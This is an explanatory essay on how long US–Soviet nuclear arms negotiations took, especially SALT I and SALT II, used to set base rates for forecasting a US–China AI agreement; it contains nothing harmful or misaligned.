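# How long US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control agreements took, and what that says about a US–China AI agreement

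## The forecasting question and the terms it needs

Between 1963 and 2010 the United States negotiated many agreements on nuclear weapons, first with the Soviet Union and after 1991 with Russia. Some took only weeks or months to negotiate. START I, which cut long-range missiles and bombers, took more than twelve years from the delegations' first meeting to the day it took effect, and two other major treaties never took effect. This is probably the best record of two rival powers bargaining over a dangerous technology. If Washington and Beijing negotiate over artificial intelligence, it can help estimate how long they will take to sign an agreement and how long it will be before that agreement binds them.

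Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials had held the first one by late September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

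In *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory briefing, Miller (2021) notes that arms control agreements can limit capabilities, regulate behavior or increase transparency. For AI, a limit on capabilities might be a cap on compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. A rule that a human must approve every major strike would regulate behavior. An incident channel, a standing line through which two governments warn each other of accidents or dangerous events, would mostly add transparency. "A US–China AI agreement by 2028" could mean any of these, and there is no reason to expect them to take equally long.

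### The outside view

A forecaster who takes the outside view first looks up how similar efforts turned out, whereas most people would begin with the case itself: what Trump and Xi want, how the dispute over chip exports is going, which party runs the Senate. The similar past cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the event in question happened among them. The forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts up or down for whatever is peculiar to the present case.

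Suppose an American and a Russian president have just signed a treaty on nuclear forces, and a forecaster wants to know the probability that it will be in force by the end of the next calendar year. From 1972 to 2010 the two countries signed seven treaties that limited missiles, bombers, warheads or missile defenses. Going by the years that Miller gives, one took effect in the year of signature, three in the year after and one three years after, while two never took effect. The base rate is therefore four in seven, or 57 percent. The base rate for ever taking effect is five in seven, or 71 percent. The forecaster can start from 57 percent and go lower on learning that many senators dislike the treaty, though how much lower is a matter of judgment.

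The two treaties that never took effect belong in the count even though they have no duration to average. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning they had not reached the end point when counting stopped. Dropping them would raise the first figure from 57 to 80 percent and the second to 100, which is absurd for a question about whether treaties take effect. The result also depends on which treaties are in the reference class. In 1974 and 1976 Washington and Moscow signed two treaties that capped the size of underground nuclear explosions, and neither entered into force until 1990. Counting them lowers the first figure to four in nine, or 44 percent. With so few cases, adding or removing one can move the answer by ten points or more, so a base rate from this record is only a rough starting point.

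A base rate is still worth having, because forecasts built only from the details of a case leave out events nobody thought to consider. When Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, a careful observer would have studied the arguments in the Senate. In December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with the treaty's text, and shortly afterwards Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate's consideration. A base rate makes some allowance for such events, since the older cases had surprises too.

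### Five dates at which a clock can start or stop

A duration needs a start and a stop. An arms negotiation offers five dates that could serve as one or the other.

1. First proposal: one government puts the idea of an agreement to the other.
2. Agreement to talk: both governments commit themselves to negotiations.
3. First session: the two delegations meet to negotiate formally for the first time.
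4. Signature: both governments sign the text, which does not yet make a treaty binding.
5. Entry into force: the agreement becomes legally binding on both sides.

The choice of starting point changes the answer a great deal. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history by Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of the New START treaty, traces the first American proposal to limit missile defenses to a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The delegations first met in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. The treaty took about five years counting from the proposal, or two and a half counting from the delegations' first meeting.

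First proposals make a poor starting point because they are hard to identify and because most proposals never lead to a treaty. The United States made its first proposal on missile defenses at Glassboro in 1967, but in 1946 Bernard Baruch had already presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had answered with its own plan. Counting from the first proposal to control nuclear weapons at all could add 21 years. The Baruch plan failed, as did many later proposals, and a list of signed treaties leaves them out. Measuring from proposal to signature using only signed treaties would therefore make proposals look more likely to succeed than they are.

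An agreement to talk is easier to date, since governments usually announce it. But the announcement takes little effort, and a year or more can pass before the talks begin.

The first session is the better default starting point. Historians can usually date it to the day, and by then both governments have chosen delegates and given them instructions. But leaders sometimes do the real bargaining in private before the delegations meet, and a formal session may not involve negotiating a text. The second problem matters for AI because the official Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the AI dialogue as a forum for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and it is debatable whether an exchange of views counts as the start of negotiations.

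The measured period can end at signature or at entry into force. Negotiators largely control when a treaty is signed, but its entry into force also depends on legislatures, which have other business and disputes. START II, the second of the two treaties that never took effect, shows how long the process can continue after signature. The presidents signed it in 1993, the US Senate approved it in 1996, and the Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, on conditions that the United States did not meet. A question about when there will be "a deal" could refer to either date, so it needs to specify which. A duration with no other label is best read as the time from first session to signature, with the time from signature to entry into force counted separately.

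The forecaster has to settle all this before comparing any cases. Someone who chooses the start and end points after looking at the cases can get almost any answer, often without meaning to. An observer who expects an AI agreement to be slow will tend to date the ABM Treaty from Glassboro, while an optimist will tend to date it from 1969. Using different start points for different cases is even worse, because a median that mixes times from a summit with times from a first session does not describe anything. The AI agreement must also be timed the same way as the old cases. If the base rate runs from first session to signature, a forecaster cannot apply it from the date of a summit.

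### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

In American practice, a treaty is a binding agreement that needs the Senate's advice and consent, meaning approval by two thirds of the senators present. That approval is hard to get, but Miller observes that a treaty inspires more confidence that the agreement will last.

An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the United States makes it without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. One example is the Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

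A political commitment is a public promise between governments with no legal force. In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and then Russian presidents promised in speeches, without any negotiated text, to withdraw or reduce many of their shorter-range nuclear weapons. The promises included no means of checking compliance, and by 2020 the State Department had concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its own. The November 2026 understanding on military AI also looks like a political commitment, with little detail. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

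Which of the five dates an agreement has depends on its type. A political commitment never enters into force, because it is not legally binding, and it may not be signed. If it takes effect at all, it does so when the leaders announce it. A question such as "When will a US–China AI agreement enter into force?" therefore excludes political commitments, even if its writer did not mean to.

### The weapons, in outline

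Most of these talks centered on strategic weapons, which had the range to reach the other superpower's homeland. These were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube from which a missile is fired, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive the missile carries. In the 1970s both countries began to put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a separate target (MIRV). The number of missiles then became a much poorer guide to the number of warheads. Under START I's counting rules, for example, each SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile, counted as ten warheads. Intermediate-range missiles were a separate group with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, enough to threaten European capitals or Moscow from launchers in Europe.

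Neither side could hope to stop a full attack, so each relied on being able to retaliate. Missile defenses, meaning interceptor missiles and the radars that guide them, threatened that ability. If each country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's, the victim can still retaliate with 100, enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker has 100 interceptors that never miss, it can stop the entire retaliation. The same interceptors would stop only a tenth of a first strike by all 1,000 warheads. Defenses of this size are therefore most useful to the country that strikes first, even if it built them only for protection.

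The threatened country can respond by building more warheads. Since only one in ten survives an attack, it needs 1,000 new warheads to offset 100 interceptors. Real interceptors often miss, and a real attack would not destroy exactly nine tenths of the warheads, but the general conclusion holds. A limit on missiles would not have lasted long if defenses were unlimited. The Americans made this argument to the Soviet leaders at Glassboro, and it explains why the two governments kept having to deal with offense and defense together.

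In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one country arms because it is afraid, its rival sees the new weapons as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe and poorer. An agreed limit can stop this cycle, but only if each side believes the other is keeping to it. A government that kept to a limit while its rival secretly broke it might lose the ability to retaliate.

So each wanted verification, the means of checking that the other was complying. In Miller's account, the traditional American standard required that a country could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. It did not require certainty. At first the two sides relied on what the treaties call national technical means, chiefly satellites and radars that each country operated for itself. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot count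 the warheads in a storage bunker. Gottemoeller explains that the treaties therefore concentrated on missiles and launchers, which each side could watch the other destroy. The two sides agreed to let foreign inspectors onto military sites only in the INF Treaty of 1987, after long Soviet resistance, and they also had to negotiate what each would allow the other to see.

### The agreements

These are the main cases, by year of signature, with what each one limited.

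- Hotline agreement, 1963: no weapons; it set up a direct emergency link between Washington and Moscow.
- Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963: nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- ABM Treaty, 1972: missile defenses, to two sites per country with up to 100 launchers each, and to one site after a 1974 protocol.
- Interim Agreement, 1972: launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines, frozen for five years. The talks that produced this and the ABM Treaty are known as SALT I.
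- SALT II, 1979: the total of long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with the same ceiling for both countries. It never entered into force.
- INF Treaty, 1987: all ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, nuclear or not, which both sides had to destroy.
- START I, 1991: 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers on each side, and 6,000 warheads.
- START II, 1993: 3,000 to 3,500 warheads on each side, and no land-based missiles with more than one. It never entered into force.
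- Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or the Moscow Treaty), 2002: 1,700 to 2,200 warheads on each side by the end of 2012, with no verification provisions of its own.
- New START, 2010: 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

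## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1967–1972

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement came out of a single negotiation, SALT I, which ended when Nixon and Brezhnev signed both texts in Moscow on 26 May 1972. A forecaster could put its length at one year or at more than eight, depending on when they think it began.

The longest estimate of how long SALT I took starts in January 1964, when the United States proposed at a disarmament conference in Geneva that it and the Soviet Union freeze their strategic forces. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the Soviet government refused because the Americans had more weapons at the time. That start date is probably too early, since the proposal was rejected, but the later possible dates have problems too.

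### From the first letter to the announcement

In November 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union was beginning to deploy missile defenses. Lyndon Johnson was under pressure to build an American system but tried for an agreement first. On 27 January 1967 his ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, delivered a personal letter for the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to a declassified history that the agency's staff compiled after Johnson left office (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). In March Thompson offered to open talks in Moscow on 12 April but received no answer. Both approaches came before Glassboro, where Gottemoeller places the first American proposal.

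Neither government was ready to negotiate. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any limit on missile improvements and did not trust satellites and other unilateral intelligence to catch cheating. Senior officials decided to invite the Soviets anyway, without agreeing among themselves on terms. Kosygin did not accept that defenses were a problem. In February he told a London news conference that a defensive system "is not a cause of the arms race".

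He said much the same at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June 1967, at a meeting arranged in haste while Kosygin was in New York for a United Nations session on the Six-Day War. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* compiles the exchanges on missiles. Johnson had brought McNamara and repeatedly asked when and where he could meet Soviet experts. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real source of tension and that any talks had to cover both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson said he agreed. Kosygin was also shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which he saw as a commercial approach to the question. On the second day he said that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first. The meeting ended without a date for talks, and in September McNamara announced a light American missile defense, aimed mainly at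 China.

Johnson wrote again in January 1968 and got no immediate reply. He wrote once more on 2 May, and Kosygin answered on 21 June. Johnson then suggested that they make a joint announcement on 1 July, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. Kosygin accepted on 27 June, six days after his reply, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letters.

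Moscow did not agree to talks until 1968. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributes the change to better relations, as tension in the Middle East eased and the two governments worked together on the NPT. The missile balance probably mattered too. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, while the Soviet force kept growing and had around 1,000 when the talks opened. By then, a limit would no longer have left the Soviet Union a distant second.

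### Czechoslovakia and a new president

On 19 August 1968 the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October, and the next day Kosygin proposed that delegations open the arms talks in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August, but on the night of the 20th Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms, and Johnson postponed the announcement. According to the Office of the Historian's summary of Johnson's Soviet policy, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford had warned in late July of a possible invasion and advised against a hurried summit, but planning had continued.

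Johnson kept pursuing the talks. In September his national security adviser sent Moscow a draft statement of principles for strategic arms limits, and the Soviet government accepted it, adding one word and proposing some other additions. But Charles Bohlen, a senior diplomat and Soviet specialist, warned that a summit would look like forgiveness for the invasion. Richard Nixon then won the November election and let Moscow know that he objected to a meeting before he took office. In late November Clifford had urged Johnson to go ahead, saying "It could be a year before a Nixon team is ready to do this." The talks opened almost exactly a year later.

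The Soviet government declared itself ready for arms talks on 20 January 1969, the day of Nixon's inauguration. Nixon first wanted a full review. He also wanted linkage, which would make progress in the talks depend on Soviet conduct in Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, briefed him to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that progress depended on "specific settlements, not personal diplomacy", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their first meeting. In May, Thompson told Dobrynin that Washington hoped to discuss a date soon. Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed, according to an Office of the Historian document.

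On 11 June Secretary of State William Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States could start on 30 or 31 July, according to another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. This time the Soviet side was slow to reply. Dobrynin then went to the White House to propose starting in Helsinki on 17 November, and the delegations met there that day.

### Defenses alone, or offense too

The delegations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, in sessions of several months with long breaks between them. They spent the first round learning each other's positions and began to discuss specific packages of limits only in spring 1970. The two forces were hard to compare because the Soviet Union had more and heavier land-based missiles in production, while the United States led in bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet delegation also wanted to count American aircraft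 in and around Europe as strategic, since they could reach Soviet territory. The Americans refused because these aircraft protected allies and the Soviet Union had its own shorter-range weapons facing Europe.

The dispute over scope was harder to resolve. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed limiting missile defenses first and leaving offensive weapons for later, while Nixon insisted on dealing with both at once. The two governments had nearly reversed their positions since Glassboro, where Kosygin had refused to discuss defenses by themselves. Their interests had changed as the Soviet arsenal grew. According to the State Department narrative reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year during the talks, and a limit on defenses alone would have left it free to continue.

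It would also have cost Nixon his main source of leverage, a proposed missile defense called Safeguard, with up to twelve sites, which he hoped to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. Congress was never keen to pay for it. In August 1969 the program survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie (Burr 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). In April 1970 the American delegation offered to let each side defend only its capital, probably on the assumption that the Soviets would refuse. The Soviets showed interest and strongly reaffirmed it in August, which left the administration asking Congress for missile defense sites that its own proposal would have banned.

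Kissinger broke the deadlock through private talks with Dobrynin, which the two men came to call the Channel. Neither Rogers nor the secretary of defense knew about them, and nor did Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* follows the talks through Nixon's secret White House recordings. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed that the United States would accept a treaty on missile defenses if the Soviet Union stopped starting new ICBM silos while the two sides negotiated a fuller limit. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Soviet leadership agreed in principle. The Soviets did not accept the outline until late April, and Dobrynin attributed the delay to the Communist Party congress of 30 March to 9 April. In mid-May Kissinger was still pressing for the word "simultaneously" in Kosygin's letter, to make sure that Moscow could not take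 the defense treaty and delay the freeze. He settled for a promise that the joint announcement would link the two.

On 20 May 1971, Nixon announced that the two governments would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defenses, and would agree on "certain measures" for offensive weapons at the same time. Within days, the Soviet delegation in Vienna was arguing that the freeze on offensive weapons could wait until the defense treaty was complete. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin and told the American ambassador to the talks on Berlin's status to stall those talks until the Soviets gave way.

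It is debatable how much time the secret talks saved. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger calls the Channel the main venue for relations between the two countries from 1971 and credits it with the May understanding. The timing strongly supports this view, because the formal talks had stagnated since the previous autumn and the private ones produced an outline in a little over four months. But Burr notes that Kissinger had told Dobrynin at the beginning of 1970 that Washington might consider a limited agreement, while Smith's delegation was still pursuing a comprehensive one. This gave the Soviets less reason to bargain seriously with the delegation. If Burr is right, Kissinger helped prolong the deadlock he later broke. Burr also stresses that the delegations wrote the ABM Treaty article by article, including difficult provisions on lasers and other future defenses, and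 that they could not have done this through occasional secret messages.

### The last bargaining

The May understanding left open how many defense sites each country could keep, what the freeze would cover and when it would begin. Nixon and Kissinger had hoped for a summit in autumn 1971, but that October the governments announced one in Moscow for May 1972, which gave both delegations a deadline. Kissinger made a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972 to narrow the remaining differences.

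Some terms, including limits on the size of missile silos, were still unsettled when Nixon arrived. The freeze banned building new silos and converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but a government could get around these bans by enlarging its existing silos. On 23 May Brezhnev irritably told the Americans, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes", according to a transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2010). Kissinger answered that it was more complicated than that. The final text allowed no significant increase in silo dimensions, and the two sides agreed that an increase of more than 10 to 15 percent would count as significant. They signed on 26 May.

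Some critics think the deadline led the United States to accept a worse deal. *The Strategic Concept*, a Cornell University Press chapter on the arms adviser Paul Nitze, describes Nixon and Kissinger as rushing to get an interim agreement before the November 1972 election and giving up a stronger bargaining position later. Nixon certainly had the election in mind. On the recordings that Garrity and Mahan describe, he often returned to the credit that John Kennedy had won for the 1963 test ban. A negotiation may therefore be shorter because a president is willing to settle for less.

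### Why a freeze came before reductions

The Interim Agreement stopped work on additional ICBM silos after 1 July 1972 and capped launchers on submarines, both for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600. On submarines, the United States could go from 656 launch tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring older launchers. The agreement did not restrict bombers or the number of warheads (Arms Control Association, *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, 2019).

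A cut would have forced the two governments to decide what counted as equal, such as how many heavy Soviet missiles were worth one American bomber or one American submarine missile with several warheads. Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, argues that the two countries never had more than a vague common theory of strategic stability, so they had to work out each treaty's limits afresh, which slowed every negotiation. A freeze avoided most of this problem by taking the two forces as they stood. It was also easier to check, since satellites could spot a new silo under construction.

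The five-year term made the unequal numbers tolerable, because neither leader had to tell his generals that the other side would permanently have more of some weapon. Both promised to keep negotiating, and the United States formally stated that it might leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement on offensive weapons followed within five years. Each government could also continue the modernization it cared about most. Because the freeze was an executive agreement, it did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

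A freeze is easy to agree on only when neither side thinks it will be stuck behind the other. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964. In February 1967 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko complained that the Americans were using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing situation, and called for reductions to strictly limited numbers. He had reason to be suspicious. Two weeks later, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its deputy director told colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, and that reductions could come afterwards. By 1972 the Soviet Union led in missile launchers and the United States in warheads and bombers, so each could regard a freeze as fair, or at least bearable. The two sides left the harder bargaining over equal limits to SALT II.

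### Counting the years

The ABM Treaty entered into force on 3 October 1972, after the Senate had approved it in August, and the Interim Agreement took effect the same day. With both end dates fixed, the starting date produces these durations:

| Starting date | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's first letter, 27 January 1967 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Glassboro, 23 June 1967 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
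| Announcement of talks, 1 July 1968 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| First session, 17 November 1969 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Joint understanding, 20 May 1971 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The Glassboro summit is a particularly weak starting point for the count because Johnson had already made his offer and Kosygin did not accept it there. Counting from the first negotiating session avoids that problem but leaves out the delays before the talks opened.

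The delegations met thirteen and a half months after 30 September 1968, the date Kosygin had proposed. The invasion accounts for almost four of those months, up to Nixon's inauguration. Nixon's review took another six, to the end of July 1969, and the last three and a half were spent waiting for the Soviet reply and then for the date it proposed. This split is somewhat artificial because the causes compounded each other. Had the talks opened under Johnson, Nixon would have inherited a running negotiation and might have paused it only briefly, so the invasion probably delayed the talks by more than four months.

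Disagreements over substance took up most of the time after the first session. Negotiators in the delegations and the Channel needed eighteen months to agree that a treaty limiting missile defenses and a freeze on offensive weapons would be concluded together, and twelve more to agree on the two texts. The Party congress and the maneuvering over Berlin added some weeks, but the main obstacle was that each government wanted to limit the weapons in which the other was gaining.

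A forecaster who starts from an announcement of talks has to add an estimate of the wait before the first session, which was sixteen and a half months for SALT I.

The United States and the Soviet Union held the first SALT I session on 17 November 1969 and signed the agreements 2.5 years later, on 26 May 1972. The agreements entered into force on 3 October 1972, after a further 0.4 years. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, a change of US president and a slow Soviet reply had delayed the opening of the talks by thirteen and a half months.

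## SALT II, 1972–1979: seven years of talks and no ratification

The two governments began the SALT II talks in Geneva on 21 November 1972, seven weeks after the SALT I agreements took effect. They wanted to replace the Interim Agreement, which was due to expire in October 1977. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted equal numbers of missile launchers and bombers, a start on reductions, and some restraint on new technology. The two governments took 6.6 years to sign a treaty, compared with 2.5 for SALT I, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

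### Equal totals and multiple warheads

The 1972 freeze had left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, and many in Congress disliked that. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington, attached an amendment to Congress's approval of the Interim Agreement demanding equality in any later treaty. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) describes how the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all struggled to meet that demand. The Soviets argued that they needed a larger arsenal because they also faced British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons, as well as American aircraft based within reach of Soviet territory. SALT I had set aside the question of those aircraft, which now came up again.

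Missiles with several warheads (MIRVs) made equality harder to define. When SALT I opened in 1969, the Soviets asked for a ban on them, while the Americans wanted to remain free to develop them. The United States began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union started testing its own in 1973 and had several hundred in place by 1979. Soviet missiles were generally larger and could eventually carry more warheads each, so a technology the United States had refused to give up began to look like a Soviet advantage.

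Once missiles carry many warheads, equal numbers of missiles no longer make the two sides equally safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos. With ten per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker would have 800 left.

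By the time the negotiators agreed to limit missiles with multiple warheads, both governments had built factories and war plans around them, and a ban was no longer achievable. Satellite images also could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The negotiators eventually agreed that once either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. This solved much of the verification problem, but the ceiling on these missiles was higher than the number either side had deployed when their leaders agreed on it.

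### Watergate and Vladivostok

Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow in June 1974, while the Watergate scandal was destroying Nixon's presidency. They did not agree on a new limit for offensive weapons, and Nixon resigned in August. His successor, Gerald Ford, accepted the existing American position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its SALT II documents. Keeping that position probably saved months. Kissinger, who stayed on as secretary of state, settled much of a framework in Moscow in October, and Ford and Brezhnev completed it near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November.

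Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have a total of up to 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the launchers could hold missiles with multiple warheads. The limits would last through 1985. Brezhnev accepted equal totals without counting the American aircraft in and around Europe, and Ford gave up asking for a cut in heavy Soviet missiles.

After November 1974, SALT II took another 4.6 years to be signed. A forecaster at the time would have expected a treaty by the end of 1975 based on SALT I, which needed only one more year after the joint understanding of May 1971.

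### The Backfire bomber and the cruise missile

The Vladivostok statement did not name any type of bomber. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker 1980), a State Department seminar study by an Air Force colonel, describes what followed. Kissinger told reporters right after the meeting that the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, would not count towards the 2,400 limit. After Jackson's office objected, Kissinger let the American delegation raise the matter. In February 1975 the Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty that left the Backfire out. By March the Americans had a draft that included it.

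The two sides disagreed partly about what the Soviet Backfire bomber could do. It could reach targets across Europe and return. On a one-way flight at high altitude it could perhaps also reach the United States and land in a third country, though the CIA estimated a much shorter range than the Pentagon's intelligence agency did. The Soviets called it a medium bomber and assigned about half of the planes to their navy. Counting it toward the treaty's limits would have forced them to scrap another bomber or launcher for every Backfire they built. At Helsinki in July 1975 Brezhnev gave Ford his personal word that it could not be used against the United States, which made it harder for him to compromise later. Croker says the Backfire was not one of the major issues in SALT II, yet it remained in dispute until the day before the signing.

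The other dispute was over cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The Americans were ahead in developing them and saw them as a cheap way to keep their bomber force effective, while the Soviets wanted tight restrictions. As in SALT I, each government most wanted to limit the weapon in which the other was gaining.

Kissinger took two offers to Moscow in January 1976. Under the second, the Soviets could have up to 275 Backfires until 1982, and the United States could put long-range cruise missiles on a limited number of ships. The Soviets refused, and the Pentagon also had doubts. Ford then suggested a separate three-year arrangement for both weapons, which the Soviets rejected too. By then Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination and attacking him for being soft on Moscow, which made a treaty a political liability. Ford reluctantly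 concluded that a treaty was impossible in an election year. Nixon's hopes of reelection had helped to speed up SALT I in 1972, but a forecaster cannot assume that an approaching election will always hurry a president.

### Carter's March 1977 proposal

During the campaign, Jimmy Carter had sent word to Brezhnev that he favored signing a treaty based on Vladivostok, but once in office he wanted more. He also listened to Jackson, who sent him a memo rejecting the existing options. In March 1977 a small group of senior officials prepared a new offer that would cut the total from 2,400 to 2,000 or fewer and greatly reduce heavy Soviet missiles and land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Carter said he was "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance insisted on also taking a fallback proposal that kept the Vladivostok numbers and left the Backfire and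 cruise missiles for later talks.

The Soviets rejected both. Carter had discussed the details in public first, and Vance had given Dobrynin much less notice than Kissinger used to. Soviet leaders also resented Carter's criticism of their human rights record. The proposals might have failed even with more tactful diplomacy. The main one asked for the deepest cuts in the land-based missiles the Soviet Union relied on most, and it reopened a bargain that Brezhnev had defended against skeptics in his own leadership. The fallback would have left American cruise missiles unlimited for the time being.

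The proposal caused only a short direct delay. By May the two sides were working on a three-part agreement: a treaty through 1985 based on Vladivostok, a protocol of about three years for the hardest questions, and a statement of principles for the next round. The proposal did more damage at home. In *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a Rand Corporation paper, Platt (1982) argues that critics unfavorably compared everything Carter accepted afterwards to the proposal.

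In October 1977 Carter said publicly that the two sides might sign within weeks, but it took another twenty months. Brezhnev would not let the delegations negotiate on the Backfire bomber, so Vance had to handle it privately with Dobrynin and Gromyko. The Americans also kept finding loopholes to close. One question was whether to count cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since nobody could tell them from nuclear ones. In December 1978 Vance thought he was close to finishing when Gromyko began disputing minor points and reopening settled ones, according to Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*. Carter had just announced that the United States would recognize the People's Republic of China, and the Soviets put off the summit.

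Vance and Dobrynin met some 25 times between January and late May 1979. At the Vienna summit in June, Gromyko still refused to confirm that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. Brezhnev gave way the next day, saying "another Soviet concession!" He and Carter signed the treaty on 18 June.

### What the treaty limited

| | Vladivostok, November 1974 | SALT II, June 1979 |
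|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,320, now including bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| Of these, launchers for ballistic missiles | No separate limit | 1,200 |
| Of these, land-based ICBM launchers | No separate limit | 820 |
| Backfire | Not mentioned | Not counted; a Soviet statement promised not to give it intercontinental range or build it faster |
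| Expiry | End of 1985 | End of 1985 |

The treaty also allowed each country only one new type of ICBM and barred it from adding warheads to existing types. The protocol, which would have run to the end of 1981, barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBMs or any land- or sea-based cruise missile with a range of more than 600 kilometers.

The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the required Soviet cut at about 270 launchers and bombers, while American forces were already below the ceiling. After 4.6 more years of bargaining, the overall ceiling was 6 percent below the Vladivostok figure. The new sublimits and warhead rules were more substantial gains.

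### The Senate

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. With all 100 senators voting he needed 67, so 34 could defeat it, and there had been signs of trouble for two years. In March 1977 the Senate had confirmed Paul Warnke as chief SALT negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. His opponents thought he was too soft. Platt points out that they had six more votes than they would need to block a treaty. But the Warnke vote was hardly a reliable count of votes against a treaty, since the same Senate approved the Panama Canal treaties in 1978 with one vote to spare.

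Jackson had rejected SALT II before the signing. The Senate Republican leader, Howard Baker, announced in July that he would work to defeat it unless Carter and the Soviets changed it, The Press' *'No' to S.A.L.T* (1979) reported. Some supporters of disarmament were also unhappy, but because they wanted real reductions. George McGovern, a liberal Democrat, would vote for the treaty only if the Senate also called for such reductions in the next one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979).

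The Foreign Relations Committee began hearings in July, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees held their own. In *S.A.L.T. fight starts*, NZPA-Reuter expected the full Senate to vote perhaps in November. But on 30 August the Foreign Relations chairman, Frank Church, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church supported the treaty, but he faced a difficult reelection and said the Senate would not approve it while the troops remained. They had probably been there since the early 1960s. Carter called the situation unacceptable, but on 1 October he settled for Soviet assurances and closer surveillance. The dispute took up much of September, and the committee finished its hearings only in October.

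Later that month the treaty's prospects improved. The majority leader, Robert Byrd, endorsed it, and the committee defeated John Glenn's verification amendments, which might have required renegotiation. Even so, a Senate source called the floor vote "too close to call" (Guidry 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*).

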